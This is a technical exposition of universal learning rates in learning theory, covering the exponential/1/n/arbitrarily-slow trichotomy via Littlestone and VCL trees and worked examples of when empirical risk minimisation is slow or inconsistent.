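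For the k intervals, Antos and Lugosi rule this out. The part of the error they count is at most about 4 times the average, whatever the thresholds are. So a few choices can't account for the whole average at each n, and at least one choice must be bad infinitely often.

The result also holds for any class that contains a copy of the k intervals, for instance along k separate curves in space. In d dimensions, this gives k = d for half-spaces, 2d for boxes with sides parallel to the axes, d + 1 for balls, and md for neural networks with one hidden layer of m threshold units. For these classes, k is equal or close to the number of free parameters.

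### Classes with no guaranteed rate

At the other extreme, H contains every measurable rule. Some learners, such as suitable nearest-neighbour rules, still have error tending to zero for every realizable P. But Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi (1996) explain in *Slow Rates of Convergence* that no learner can guarantee a rate, so this class requires arbitrarily slow rates.

A smaller class is enough because, according to Bousquet and colleagues, the proof uses only an infinite list of points x₁, x₂, x₃, … such that, for every n, the rules in H produce all 2^n patterns on the first n points.

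The class of all finite subsets of the real line has such a list, and its rate depends on how realizability is defined. Antos and Lugosi require the target to belong to H. The class then has an exponential rate, because a learner can give label 1 to exactly the points it has already seen with label 1, and it can miss only finitely many points. The definition used here only requires H to contain sets arbitrarily close to the target. Finite sets can approximate infinite ones, so the learner can miss infinitely many points, and the class requires arbitrarily slow rates.

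A learning curve for one particular distribution can be quite regular even when the class has no guaranteed rate. Let H contain all subsets of the positive whole numbers, and let P draw x with probability 0.61/x², where 0.61 makes the probabilities sum to 1. After n examples, the unseen numbers have a total probability of about 0.69/√n. If a coin flip fixes each number's label, every learner's error averages half of that, or 0.0035 at 10,000 examples. A neat power law in an experiment therefore does not imply a guarantee for the class. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) reviews evidence that well-behaved learning curves often look like power laws or exponentials, and also draws attention to curves that are not well behaved.

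### Three rates and no others

By 1998 there were thus examples of three universal rates: exponential, 1/n and arbitrarily slow. Schuurmans had asked for a characterisation of the exponential classes that goes beyond chains. Bousquet and colleagues answered this in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, a preprint of 2020 that appeared at a conference in 2021. They proved that there are no other optimal rates in the realizable case. For every class H with at least three rules, under the usual measurability condition, exactly one of the following holds:

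- H has no infinite Littlestone tree, and its optimal universal rate is exponential.
- H has an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree, and its optimal universal rate is 1/n.
- H has an infinite VCL tree and requires arbitrarily slow rates.

So no class has an optimal universal rate of 1/n², 1/√n or log(n)/n. The theorem is about the best learner for each class. That learner may be improper, and ERM can be slower.

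Requiring three rules excludes trivial cases, such as a class containing only a rule and its opposite, which a single example tells apart. With three rules, two of them must agree at some point x and disagree at another point x′. Let P draw each point with probability 1/2. With probability 2^(−n), a sample of n examples contains only x, and the learner has to guess the label of x′. For each n, the learner's expected error is therefore at least 2^(−n−2) when the labels come from at least one of these two rules. This bound must hold for one of the rules at infinitely many n, so no learner beats an exponential rate.

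### Littlestone trees

A Littlestone tree is a binary tree with a point of the domain at each node and two branches from each node, one for the label 0 and one for the label 1. Every finite path from the root must be consistent with some rule in H. The tree is named after Nick Littlestone, who in 1988 studied learners that predict one label at a time.

For thresholds on the real line, where a rule with threshold t gives label 1 to every point from t upwards, the first three levels can look like this:

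```
                    1/2
              0 /         \ 1
            3/4             1/4
          0/   \1         0/   \1
        7/8     5/8     3/8     1/8
```

The path 1/2 → 1, 1/4 → 0, 3/8 → 1 is consistent with every threshold above 1/4 and up to 3/8. Whatever the labels so far, an interval of possible thresholds remains, and its midpoint can be the next node. The class therefore has an infinite Littlestone tree.

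The class of thresholds on the whole numbers has Littlestone trees of every finite depth but no infinite one, because each choice of root limits the depth. If the root is 1,000 and its label is 1, only the thresholds from 1 to 1,000 remain. Each further level must split the remaining rules in two along every path, so at most nine more levels fit below, since ten would need 2^10 = 1,024 rules. With a million at the root, there is room for 19 more levels.

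The theorem depends on the difference between one infinite tree and finite trees of every depth. If H has an infinite tree, an opponent who chooses the examples can force mistakes forever. If H has trees of every finite depth but no infinite tree, the opponent can still force as many mistakes as they like, but has to commit to a number in advance by choosing the root.

On all the integers, including negative ones, the root alone does not limit the depth. If the root is 0 with label 1, infinitely many thresholds remain below it. If the next point is −1,000 with label 0, only 1,000 thresholds remain. Some paths therefore have limited depth after at most two levels, so again no infinite tree exists.

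### VCL trees

A VCL (Vapnik-Chervonenkis-Littlestone) tree has sets of points at its nodes instead of single points. Counting the root as level 1, each node on level k has k points and 2^k branches, one for each way to label those points. As before, every finite path from the root must be consistent with some rule in H. The rules consistent with the path to a node on level k therefore shatter its k points.

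For the class of all subsets of the whole numbers, we can put {1} at the root, {2, 3} at both nodes on the second level, {4, 5, 6} at all eight nodes on the third level, and so on. The class allows every labelling of these points, so this is an infinite VCL tree. Thresholds have no VCL tree with two levels, because they shatter no set of two points.

A class of VC dimension d has no VCL tree with more than d levels. Every VC class with at least three rules therefore has an optimal rate that is either exponential or 1/n.

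A class built from blocks shows that the converse fails. Let the domain be a union of disjoint blocks with 1, 2, 3, … points, and let each rule label some subset of a single block 1 and everything else 0. The class shatters every block, so its VC dimension is infinite. But once a point in a block of k points has label 1, at most 2^(k−1) rules remain, too few for an infinite Littlestone tree below that label. The class therefore has no infinite Littlestone tree, and hence no infinite VCL tree, so its optimal rate is exponential.

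An infinite VCL tree is also more general than the infinite list of points used in the argument for all measurable rules. Bousquet and colleagues construct a class whose domain is the points of a VCL tree. Each rule follows one path down the tree, with some labelling at each node, and labels every point off the path 0. This class shatters no set with points from two different nodes, so it has no such list, but it still requires arbitrarily slow rates.

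### Why an infinite tree slows down every learner

We turn an infinite Littlestone tree into a slow distribution P by choosing a path with coin flips. P draws the point on level k of the path with probability 2^(−k) and gives it the path's label. P is realizable because, for every k, some rule in H is correct on the first k levels, and the remaining levels have total probability 2^(−k).

In the tree for real thresholds, each label determines one more binary digit of a hidden threshold. A sample of n examples typically reaches about level log₂n. If a new point lies deeper than every point in the sample, the learner is wrong with probability 1/2, because the point's label is an independent coin flip. Such points have a total probability of order 1/n. Summing over the levels gives an expected error, averaged over the paths, of at least about 0.36/n.

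As with the k intervals, one still has to find a single path that is bad for infinitely many n. Bousquet and colleagues prove that for every learner there is a path on which the expected error is at least 1/(32n) infinitely often. This sharpens Schuurmans's bound for general dense chains to a rate of exactly 1/n.

A Littlestone tree cannot force a much slower rate in this way, because each node has only one point, which soon appears in the sample if its probability is high. In a VCL tree, P can spread a node's probability evenly over all of its points. Given any R(n) that tends to zero, Bousquet and colleagues choose a sequence of sample sizes and a level of the tree for each. The node at that level has total probability of order R(n), spread over so many points that each is missing from the sample with at least a constant probability. The levels further down have a combined probability of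 at most 1/n, so the sample often contains nothing from them that would reveal the missing labels. The learner then has to guess, and for some path its expected error is at least R(n)/40 for infinitely many n.

### From a game to a learner with few mistakes

If H has no infinite Littlestone tree, there is a learning algorithm with an exponential rate. Its construction begins with a game between an adversary and a learner. In each round, the adversary names a point and the learner labels it. The learner wins as soon as no rule in H is consistent with all the labels so far. The adversary wins if the game goes on forever.

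An infinite Littlestone tree gives the adversary a winning strategy, which is to name the root first and then follow the branch for each label. Conversely, any winning strategy for the adversary can be written as an infinite Littlestone tree. The game is a Gale-Stewart game, meaning that any win for the learner is decided after finitely many rounds. David Gale and Frank Stewart proved in 1953 that one of the two players in such a game has a winning strategy. If there is no infinite Littlestone tree, that player must be the learner.

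The learner uses this strategy to predict real labels. It keeps a record of the game. For each new point x, it looks up the label the strategy would give and predicts the opposite. If the prediction is right, the record stays the same. If it is wrong, the true label is the one the strategy gave, so the learner adds x and this label to the record, and the game advances one round.

Every mistake is thus a round of the game with true labels. If the learner made infinitely many mistakes, the strategy would eventually win, and no rule in H would be consistent with the true labels, which is impossible when H can fit the examples at every step. The learner therefore makes only finitely many mistakes, though their number may have no bound that holds for all sequences.

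Learning thresholds on the whole numbers is an example of such a strategy. The learner predicts 0 until it makes a mistake, at some number x with label 1. At most x thresholds then remain, and from then on the learner predicts the label that most of them give. Each further mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining thresholds, so the learner makes at most log₂x more mistakes. If x is 1,000, that is at most nine, but x can be any number, so no single limit holds for every x.

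Bousquet and colleagues describe the strategy for general classes with a version of the Littlestone dimension, the largest depth of a Littlestone tree. Their version can take infinite ordinal numbers as values. Thresholds on the whole numbers have dimension ω, the first infinite ordinal, because the depth is limited once the root is fixed. Thresholds on all the integers have dimension ω + 1, because a second level may have to be fixed before the depth is limited. For every point, at least one of the two labels lowers the dimension of the remaining class, and the strategy chooses such a label. Since ordinals cannot decrease forever, the game must end. This explicit description also lets them prove that the strategy is measurable, which the Gale-Stewart theorem does not guarantee. Without measurability, the probability of an error on random data might not be defined.

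### From few mistakes to an exponential rate

On random examples from a realizable P, the learner makes its last mistake at some random time T. Its prediction rule changes only when it makes a mistake, so after T the rule stays fixed and makes no more errors. By the law of large numbers, the final rule's true error is zero. The probability that the learner still has nonzero error after t examples therefore tends to zero as t grows, but possibly very slowly, because nothing is known about how T is distributed.

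A vote turns this into an exponential rate. Suppose we knew a number t* such that the learner is imperfect after t* examples with probability at most 1/4. We could cut the sample into batches of t* examples, train a fresh copy of the learner on each batch, and take a majority vote. If more than half of the copies have zero error, so does the vote. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that half or more of the copies are imperfect is at most

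e^(−n/(8t*)),

when t* divides n. For t* = 100 this is below 0.000004 at 10,000 examples. Training one copy on all the data would have no such guarantee.

The number t* depends on P, which is unknown, so the learner has to estimate a suitable batch length from the data:

1. For each length t up to n/2, cut the first half of the sample into batches of t examples and train a copy on each.
2. Test every copy on the second half of the sample, and record the fraction of copies that make at least one mistake there.
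3. Choose the smallest t for which this fraction is below 1/4.
4. Output the majority vote of the copies trained on batches of that length.

Let t* now be a length at which a copy is imperfect with probability at most 1/8. The recorded fraction at t* is below 1/4 except with exponentially small probability, so the chosen length is almost always t* or less. A shorter length is harmful only if it produces many imperfect copies that pass the test. There are only finitely many lengths below t*, and for each harmful one, more than a quarter of the copies, on average, have an error above some fixed ε > 0. Each of these copies passes the test with probability at most about (1 − ε)^(n/2), so the probability of failure is exponentially small.

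Both t* and ε depend on P. If t* is a million, the bound is uninformative until n is in the millions, even though the rate is formally exponential. The construction also requires the winning strategy for H, and the proof does not cover how long that strategy takes to compute. The construction is best read as a proof of what is possible, not as a practical algorithm.

### The learner with rate 1/n

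If H has an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree, the learner isn't guaranteed to stop making mistakes, but it can learn which label patterns never occur. In round k of the corresponding game, the adversary names k points and the learner names a pattern of k labels for them. The learner wins when no rule in H is consistent with all the patterns. It has a winning strategy because H has no infinite VCL tree.

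The learner reads through the data and compares the labels of the last k examples with the pattern that the strategy gives for those points. Each time they match, the game advances a round and k increases by one. By the same argument as before, this can happen only finitely many times. After the last match, k stays fixed, and the learner has a forbidden pattern for every list of k points that the true labels never match.

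When every set of k points has one forbidden pattern, the remaining patterns shatter no set of k points. On any finite sample, they therefore form a class of VC dimension at most k − 1, even if H has infinite VC dimension. The one-inclusion graph depends only on the patterns possible on the sample, so it gives an expected error below k/n.

Both k and the time it takes to find the forbidden patterns are random, so Bousquet and colleagues use batches again. They find patterns on many batches from the first half of the sample, choosing the batch length by a similar test. They then use the second half to build a one-inclusion predictor for each set of patterns, and the predictors take a majority vote. With high probability, at least 9/16 of the sets are correct, meaning that they contain only patterns that never occur. If the vote is wrong at a point, at least half of the predictors are wrong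 there, so at least 1/16 of all predictors are both wrong and based on a correct set. The vote's expected error is therefore at most 16 times the expected error of predictors based on correct sets, apart from exponentially small terms. This bounds the vote's expected error by C/n, where C depends on P through the batch length.

### VC dimension and universal rates compared

A class has a uniform rate exactly when its VC dimension is finite, while the two trees determine its universal rate. Bousquet and colleagues give examples of finite and infinite VC dimension with each universal rate, except for finite VC dimension with arbitrarily slow rates, which is impossible.

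| | Exponential | 1/n | Arbitrarily slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite VC dimension | Thresholds on the integers | Thresholds on the real line | Impossible |
| Infinite VC dimension | Subsets of a single block | Real thresholds and the block class side by side | All subsets of the whole numbers |

Thresholds on the integers and thresholds on the real line both have VC dimension 1 and a best uniform rate of 1/n, but their universal rates differ. The block class has no uniform rate because its VC dimension is infinite. For a fixed P, however, a learner can output "always 0" until it sees a label 1. That label identifies the block, so only a finite class remains.

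The contrast between integers and real numbers also appears in higher dimensions. Half-spaces in d-dimensional space have an infinite Littlestone tree, so their optimal rate is 1/n. On the grid of points with whole-number coordinates, half-spaces whose weights are all positive have an exponential optimal rate. The theorem is consistent with the similar split that Cohn and Tesauro saw between yes/no and real inputs. It does not predict their 1/n curves, though, because it guarantees only that some distribution is this slow, and the uniform distribution on the cube may not be one.

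## 2021: a class on which ERM is arbitrarily slow and another learner is exponentially fast

On a VC class, every ERM learner comes within a logarithmic factor of the best uniform rate, so the choice of learner hardly matters. Bousquet and colleagues show that it can matter for universal rates by giving an example of a class whose optimal rate is exponential but on which some ERM learners are arbitrarily slow.

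### Rules that cover at least half a block

The domain is a union of disjoint blocks, where block i contains 2^i points for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each rule in H gives label 1 to at least half of the points in one block and label 0 to all other points of the domain. Block 2, for example, has four points and 11 rules: six with two 1s, four with three 1s and one with four.

H has infinite VC dimension. Any labelling of any half of block i extends to a rule in H, because giving every point in the other half label 1 puts enough 1s in the block. So H shatters sets of 2^(i−1) points, for every i.

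Yet H has no infinite Littlestone tree, because only finitely many rules remain after a label 1 at the root, as with the earlier class of subsets of a single block. For example, if the root is in block 2, seven rules remain, which is enough for two more levels but not three. The optimal universal rate for H is therefore exponential.

Suppose P gives every point the label 0 and spreads the probability of each block evenly over its points. The rule "always 0" would have zero error, but it is not in H. ERM has to choose some block and, by the "at least half" condition, wrongly give label 1 to at least half of that block's points. Its true error is therefore at least half the probability of whichever block it chooses.

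### A slow ERM learner

To make ERM slow, we put the probability on blocks so large that the sample takes a long time to cover half of their points. Let the target rate be R(n) = 1/log₂n. For t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, P puts probability 2^(−t) on block number

2 + 2^(t+2) − t,

spread evenly over its points and always with label 0. These are blocks 9, 16, 31, 62 and so on. P is realizable because it never draws a point from block 1, so the rules for block 1 have a true error of zero.

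Consider an ERM learner that, when all labels in the sample are 0, goes through the list 9, 16, 31, … and stops at the first block that has at least half of its points missing from the sample. It then outputs the rule that gives label 1 to exactly that block's missing points. This rule belongs to H and makes no training errors.

After 256 examples, the learner is still at block 9, which has 512 points and half of the total probability. The sample covers at most 256 of these points, so the learner mislabels at least 256 points of probability 1/1,024 each, and its error is at least 1/4.

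Consider a sample of 65,536 examples. Block 16 has 65,536 points and probability 1/4, so the sample contains 16,384 examples from it on average. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative random number is at least twice its mean with probability at most 1/2. So with probability at least 1/2, the sample contains fewer than 32,768 examples from block 16 and misses at least half of its points. In that case the learner stops at block 16 or earlier. Every earlier block on the list has a higher probability, so the error is at least 1/8, half the probability of block 16.

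The same argument works for every t at the sample size n_t = 2^(2^(t+2)). The expected number of examples from the t-th block on the list is n_t·2^(−t), which is a quarter of the number of points in the block. With probability at least 1/2, the error is then at least half of 2^(−t). The expected error is therefore at least

2^(−t)/4 = 2^(−(t+2)) = 1/log₂(n_t).

So the learner is no faster than R at infinitely many sample sizes, under one fixed distribution. Markov's inequality gives a loose bound here. Each point of the t-th block is missing from the sample with probability close to e^(−1/4), or 0.78, so the true expected error is about three times the bound.

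| Examples | Points in the block | Probability of the block | Lower bound on expected error | Actual expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 512 | 1/2 | 0.125 | 0.39 |
| 65,536 | 65,536 | 1/4 | 0.063 | 0.19 |
| 4.3 billion | 2.1 billion | 1/8 | 0.031 | 0.097 |

The learner needs about 710 examples to bring its error below 1/4, about 182,000 to bring it below 1/8, and about 12 billion to bring it below 1/16.

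The same argument works for any rate R that tends to zero. We choose n_t as a power of 2 that is at least four times n_(t−1) and large enough for R(n_t) to be at most 2^(−t)/4. Then we put probability 2^(−t) on block 2 + log₂(n_t) − t, and the expected error at n_t is again at least R(n_t). ERM is therefore arbitrarily slow on this class. Hanneke and Xu later proved that ERM is arbitrarily slow on every class of infinite VC dimension.

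Even a program that simply tries all blocks in order of size, rather than working through a special list, can be very slow. Let P give block i the probability 0.61/i², again spread evenly and with label 0. After a million examples, block 13 is the first with at least half of its points missing, and the program's error is about 0.0023. After a billion examples, the program has reached block 21 and its error is about 0.0007, so a thousand times as much data has reduced the error by a factor of only about three.

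### Predicting 0 until a 1 appears

The simple learner for the earlier block class is exponentially fast here too. It predicts 0 everywhere until an example labelled 1 identifies the block, then runs ERM on the finite set of rules for that block.

Let q be the probability of the label 1 under a realizable P. If q = 0, the learner has no error at any sample size. If q is positive, all points that P draws with label 1 lie in a single block i, because any rule in H would miss the 1s in a second block. The sample contains no 1 with probability (1 − q)^n, and the learner's error is then q. Otherwise it outputs a rule for block i that fits the sample, and this rule can err only on points of the block that are missing from the sample. Writing p(x) for the probability of the point x, we get an expected error of at most

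q(1 − q)^n + the sum of p(x)(1 − p(x))^n over the 2^i points x in block i.

This is a finite sum of exponentially decreasing terms, so the rate is exponential.

Suppose that P is uniform on the 512 points of block 9 and gives half of them the label 1. The bound is 0.14 at 1,000 examples and 0.000057 at 5,000. If P is uniform on block 30 instead, the bound reaches 0.000057 only after about ten billion examples.

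### The choice among rules that fit

Once the sample contains a 1, only rules for that block fit the data. Every ERM learner then does the same as the fast learner, except that it may choose a different rule from a finite set. The slow learner is therefore slow only because of samples without a 1, where infinitely many rules fit and it picks one from a block with high probability.

The fast learner is improper and avoids this choice by outputting "always 0", which is not in H. But an ERM learner can also be exponentially fast if it breaks ties well. When all n labels are 0, it can pick one of the blocks from n + 1 to n + 2^n at random and give label 1 to the points of that block that are missing from the sample. Each of these blocks has at least 2^(n+1) points, so n examples cover at most half of it, and the output is in H. The 2^n blocks together have probability at most 1, so the chosen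 one has probability at most 2^(−n) on average. If P never gives the label 1, the expected error of this learner is at most 2^(−n). If the label 1 has probability q > 0, a sample contains no 1 with probability (1 − q)^n, and the earlier bound covers samples that do contain a 1.

On this class, the best ERM learner is thus exponentially fast and the worst is arbitrarily slow. Uniform convergence limits the error a bad choice can cause on a VC class, but it gives no such limit here because the VC dimension is infinite.

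### The universal Glivenko-Cantelli property

The slow learner is still consistent, meaning its expected error tends to zero under every realizable P. As with the subsets of the whole numbers, a rule that fits the sample can err only on points outside the sample, and the total probability of those points tends to zero.

A more general reason is that H is a universal Glivenko-Cantelli class, which means the largest gap tends to zero under every P. Every ERM learner on such a class is consistent, even in the agnostic case, by the three-line argument behind the uniform convergence theorem.

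The standard characterisation of these classes comes from van Handel (2010), *The universal Glivenko-Cantelli property*, and one of its conditions uses brackets. An ε-bracket is a pair of rules, a lower and an upper one, that disagree with probability at most ε under P. The lower rule never gives label 1 where the upper one gives 0. The bracket covers every rule between them, and the lower and upper rules don't have to belong to H.

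Suppose finitely many ε-brackets cover H. By the law of large numbers, the fraction of sampled points that a bracket's lower or upper rule labels 1 approaches its true probability, and this holds for all the brackets simultaneously because there are finitely many. For any rule in H, the fraction and the probability each lie between the corresponding values for the lower and upper rules of its bracket, so in a large sample they differ by at most slightly more than ε. Applying this separately to the points with label 0 and those with label 1 gives the same result for errors.

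On a countable domain, finitely many brackets are enough. For a given P, choose a finite set F of points with probability at least 1 − ε. For each pattern of labels on F, take the two rules that follow the pattern on F and give all 0s or all 1s elsewhere. Each pair forms a bracket, and these 2^|F| brackets cover every possible rule. So every class on a countable domain is a universal Glivenko-Cantelli class, including the block class and the class of all subsets of the whole numbers.

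In general, the following statements are equivalent for a class that meets a condition called separability, on any reasonable domain such as a Euclidean space:

- H is a universal Glivenko-Cantelli class.
- For every P and every ε > 0, finitely many ε-brackets cover H.
- For every P and every ε > 0, there is a finite list of rules such that every rule in H disagrees with one of them with probability at most ε.
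- H contains no Boolean σ-independent sequence. This is an infinite list of rules such that, for every infinite pattern of 0s and 1s, the rules give exactly that pattern of labels to some point of the domain.

Separability means that some countable subset of H can reproduce the labels of any rule in H on any finite set of points. Half-spaces have this property because those with rational coefficients can match any half-space on finitely many points.

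The theorem guarantees convergence but gives no rate. According to van Handel, the number of brackets can grow arbitrarily fast as ε shrinks, even for a class of VC dimension 2. For separable classes, the property also extends from independent examples to stationary sequences, in which examples may depend on one another.

### When ERM does not converge

ERM can fail on a Boolean σ-independent sequence of rules. Let the domain consist of all infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, and let rule j label each sequence with its j-th entry. Suppose the entries are independent fair coin flips under P, and the correct label is the first entry. Every other rule has a true error of 1/2 and fits n examples with probability 2^(−n). There are infinitely many of these rules and they behave independently, so with probability one some of them fit. The worst-case ERM learner can pick one of those, so its error is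 at least 1/2 at every sample size. With ten examples, it has to try about 1,000 rules to find a bad one that fits. An ERM learner that tries the rules in order would output the correct rule immediately.

The same thing happens whenever H contains a Boolean σ-independent sequence, because on a reasonable domain some P makes the rules in that sequence behave like independent coin flips. For separable classes, the universal Glivenko-Cantelli property is therefore necessary and sufficient for every ERM learner to be consistent in the realizable case. Bousquet and colleagues state this equivalence without mentioning separability.

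Without separability, it can fail. Hanneke and Xu point to the class of all finite subsets of the interval from 0 to 1, which van Handel also uses to show that his theorem needs separability. Its largest gap under the uniform distribution is one at every sample size, as in the earlier example, yet every ERM learner on this class is consistent. If P is realizable, points that individually have probability zero have label 0, except on a set of total probability zero, so every finite set labels almost all of them correctly. An ERM learner's error therefore comes only from points of positive probability that are missing from the sample, whose total probability tends to zero as the sample grows.

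Noisy labels do not change this. Every finite set has the same error on the points that individually have probability zero. At each sampled point of positive probability, ERM predicts the majority label, which is eventually the more likely one unless both labels are equally likely. So the universal Glivenko-Cantelli property is not necessary for consistency in the agnostic case either.

If we add the rule "always 1" to the finite sets, some ERM learners are no longer consistent. This is the class from the beginning, on which an ERM learner can memorise the sampled points and have a true error of one at every sample size. But an ERM learner that outputs "always 1" whenever this rule fits the sample is consistent under every realizable P, so Hanneke and Xu's description of the class as not learnable by any ERM algorithm is too strong.

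The examples so far separate three situations in which ERM can disappoint:

| Class | Best learner | Worst-case ERM |
|---|---|---|
| All subsets of the whole numbers | Arbitrarily slow | Consistent but arbitrarily slow |
| Rules that cover at least half a block | Exponential | Consistent but arbitrarily slow |
| Finite subsets of the interval from 0 to 1, and "always 1" | Arbitrarily slow | Not consistent |

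On the subsets of the whole numbers, ERM is not to blame, because no learner has a guaranteed rate. On the block class, the slowness is due to ERM's choice of rule. In the last row, a bad choice prevents convergence altogether. (Hanneke and Xu give the finite subsets without "always 1" an exponential optimal rate. That is correct only if the target must itself be a finite set, and not under the definition of realizability used here.)

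The table has no class with a fast best learner and an inconsistent ERM learner, and under the usual measurability condition no such class exists. Hanneke and Moran show that every class without an infinite VCL tree is a universal Glivenko-Cantelli class. Their proof uses a 1991 result of Richard Dudley, Evarist Giné and Joel Zinn that a class H is universal Glivenko-Cantelli unless it produces every pattern on every finite subset of some infinite set of points. Such a set would give an infinite VCL tree. So if the optimal rate of a class is exponential or 1/n, ERM can be arbitrarily slow, but its error still tends to zero.

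In 2024, Hanneke and Xu left open whether some simple property of H determines if ERM is consistent. For separable classes, the absence of a Boolean σ-independent sequence is such a property. No characterisation that covers all classes seems to have appeared by late 2026. Hanneke and Xu's 2025 paper on the agnostic case assumes the universal Glivenko-Cantelli property for part of its results. In September 2026, Høgsgaard and colleagues compiled a list of later work on universal learning. It includes multiclass, online and active learning and language generation, but nothing on the consistency of ERM.

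## 2024: two VC classes on which ERM misses the exponential rate

The block class has infinite VC dimension. On a VC class, every ERM learner has a rate of log(n)/n or better, but ERM can still have a rate of only 1/n or log(n)/n where another learner is exponentially fast. Hanneke and Xu show in their 2024 paper that both cases occur, using thresholds and singletons on the whole numbers, two of the simplest infinite classes. Both classes have VC dimension 1 and an exponential optimal rate, but worst-case ERM has the rate 1/n on the thresholds and log(n)/n on the singletons.

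### Thresholds: one step past the largest number seen

In the example that introduced realizability, each positive whole number x has probability 2^(−x) under P and always has label 0. The rule with threshold t has a true error of 2^(−(t−1)).

Let M be the largest number in the sample. Every threshold above M fits the sample, and the worst of them is M + 1, with a true error of 2^(−M). A program that tries the thresholds 1, 2, 3 and so on until one fits returns M + 1. With 1,000 examples, M is 10 or 11 nearly half the time, which gives an error of about 0.001 or 0.0005.

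The expected error is the probability that the program mislabels one more random example x, which happens exactly when x is larger than all n numbers in the sample. Among n + 1 independent draws, at most one is larger than all the others, and each is equally likely to be that one. The expected error is therefore at most 1/(n + 1).

For a lower bound, let n ≥ 2 and let m be the integer with n ≤ 2^m < 2n. A single draw exceeds m with probability 2^(−m) ≤ 1/n, so with probability at least (1 − 1/n)^n ≥ 1/4, no number in the sample exceeds m. The error is then at least 2^(−m) > 1/(2n). The expected error is therefore at least 1/(8n) for every n ≥ 2, with P fixed as n grows.

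The exact value is the sum, over m = 1, 2, 3 and so on, of the probability that x is m + 1 and all n sampled numbers are at most m:

2^(−m−1)·(1 − 2^(−m))^n.

Replacing the sum with an integral gives 0.72/(n + 1), where 0.72 is 1/(2·ln 2). The approximation is very close by n = 10. The factor 0.72 is below 1 because two or more draws tie for the largest about 28 per cent of the time.

| Examples | Lower bound, 1/(8n) | Expected error of worst-case ERM | Upper bound, 1/(n + 1) |
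|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.013 | 0.066 | 0.091 |
| 100 | 0.0013 | 0.0071 | 0.0099 |
| 1,000 | 0.00013 | 0.00072 | 0.0010 |

Hanneke and Xu prove bounds of 1/(18n) and 1/(n + 1) for the same example. (Their formula gives half the true error, but both bounds also hold for the correct value.)

The upper bound used this particular P. The star number gives an upper bound for other distributions too. Thresholds have star number 2, so every ERM learner has an expected error of at most 2/(n + 1) under every realizable P. The exact universal rate of ERM on this class is therefore 1/n.

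### Every other target is easy

Now suppose that label 1 has positive probability. Let b be the smallest number that P draws with label 1, and a the largest number that P draws with label 0. Once both are in the sample, every threshold that fits lies above a and no higher than b, and P never draws a number strictly between them. Every ERM learner then has zero error, so its expected error is at most

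(1 − P(a))^n + (1 − P(b))^n.

If P never gives the label 0, the first term drops out. The rate is exponential either way. It is also exponential if all labels are 0 but P draws only finitely many different numbers, because the error is zero once the largest has appeared.

The slow rate thus comes from a single target, "always 0", combined with a distribution that gives positive probability to arbitrarily large numbers. This target is the limit of the threshold rules as t grows. For example, suppose P(x) is still 2^(−x) but the target labels every number from 11 upwards as 1. A sample of 1,000 examples has a 38 per cent chance of containing no label 1, in which case the program cannot tell this target from "always 0". By 100,000 examples the bound above is less than 10^(−21), while the error under "always 0" is still 0.0000072. Moving the threshold further out delays the exponential drop in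 error, which never happens when the target is "always 0".

The result therefore depends on the definition of realizability. If the target had to belong to H, as Antos and Lugosi require, ERM would have an exponential rate on this class, because a threshold rule gives label 0 to only finitely many numbers. Allowing the target to be a limit of rules in H seems better for studying ERM, since a very large threshold cannot be distinguished from no threshold using a finite sample.

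Schuurmans proved that every ERM learner has an exponential rate on a finite class. This result does not extend to every chain that is not somewhere dense, because only some learners have an exponential rate on thresholds over the whole numbers.

### Singletons: why the uniform distribution is not enough

The coupon-collector argument gave a uniform rate of log(n)/n for the program that returns the singleton at the smallest missing number. The argument does not determine the universal rate, because it spreads P over more numbers as n grows, and for any fixed set of numbers the error falls exponentially.

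Hanneke and Xu's worked example for this class also uses a uniform distribution that changes with the sample size, so on its own it proves only the uniform rate. The universal rate requires a fixed distribution, which they construct in their general lower bound by combining infinitely many coupon-collector problems, one at each scale.

A simple version divides the positive whole numbers into consecutive blocks, where block t = 1, 2, 3, … contains 2^t numbers. P draws each number in block t with probability 4^(−t), always with label 0. The numbers 1 and 2 have probability 1/4 each, those from 3 to 6 have probability 1/16 each, and those from 7 to 14 have probability 1/64 each. Block t has total probability 2^(−t), and these totals add up to 1. P is realizable because the error of the singleton at n approaches 0 as n grows.

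### The rate under the block distribution

After n examples, a given number in block t is missing with probability (1 − 4^(−t))^n, or about e^(−n/4^t). Consider the sample size

n = ½·4^t·t·ln 2.

Each number in the block is then missing with probability about 2^(−t/2). Since the block has 2^t numbers, about 2^(t/2) of them are missing on average. For t = 10, the sample has 3.6 million examples and about 32 of the block's 1,024 numbers are missing.

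It is very unlikely that none is missing. If one number is missing, the others are slightly less likely to be missing, so the variance of the count is at most its mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, the count is zero with probability at most about 2^(−t/2), which tends to zero as t grows. (The true probability is far smaller.)

The smallest missing number is then in block t or an earlier block, so the program's error is at least 4^(−t). Examples from later blocks do not prevent this, because a singleton assigns the label 0 to every number except its own and so agrees with all those examples.

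To write the error in terms of n, note that 4^(−t) equals t·ln 2/(2n) at this sample size. For large t, ln n is about 2t·ln 2. The error is therefore about

ln(n)/(4n).

This happens for every large t under one fixed P, so ERM is no faster than log(n)/n. The upper bound of Blumer and colleagues for a class of VC dimension 1 has the same order, so log(n)/n is the exact universal rate of ERM on the singletons.

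The sample sizes in this argument are typical. As n grows, the program completes more blocks, and its error falls by a factor of 4 with each one. For large n, the expected error stays between roughly ln(n)/(8n) and ln(n)/(2n).

The logarithm depends on P as well as on the class. If P(x) = 2^(−x), the same program has a rate of 1/n. Its error is at most the total probability of the numbers missing from the sample, which averages 1.44/(n + 1), twice the expected error in the threshold example. The program's actual expected error is about 0.86/n.

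| Examples | Expected error, block distribution | Expected error, P(x) = 2^(−x) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0018 | 0.00086 |
| 10,000 | 0.00024 | 0.000086 |
| 100,000 | 0.000027 | 0.0000086 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000038 | 0.00000086 |

The difference comes from how many numbers have similar probabilities. Under P(x) = 2^(−x), each number is half as likely as the one before, so at any sample size there are only a few numbers that could easily be either present or missing. Under the block distribution, 2^t numbers are equally likely, and the last of them to appear takes about t·ln 2 times as long as an average one. The probability of x under the block distribution is always between 1/(x + 1)² and 4/(x + 1)², which is close to an ordinary power law, so the distribution is less artificial than it looks.

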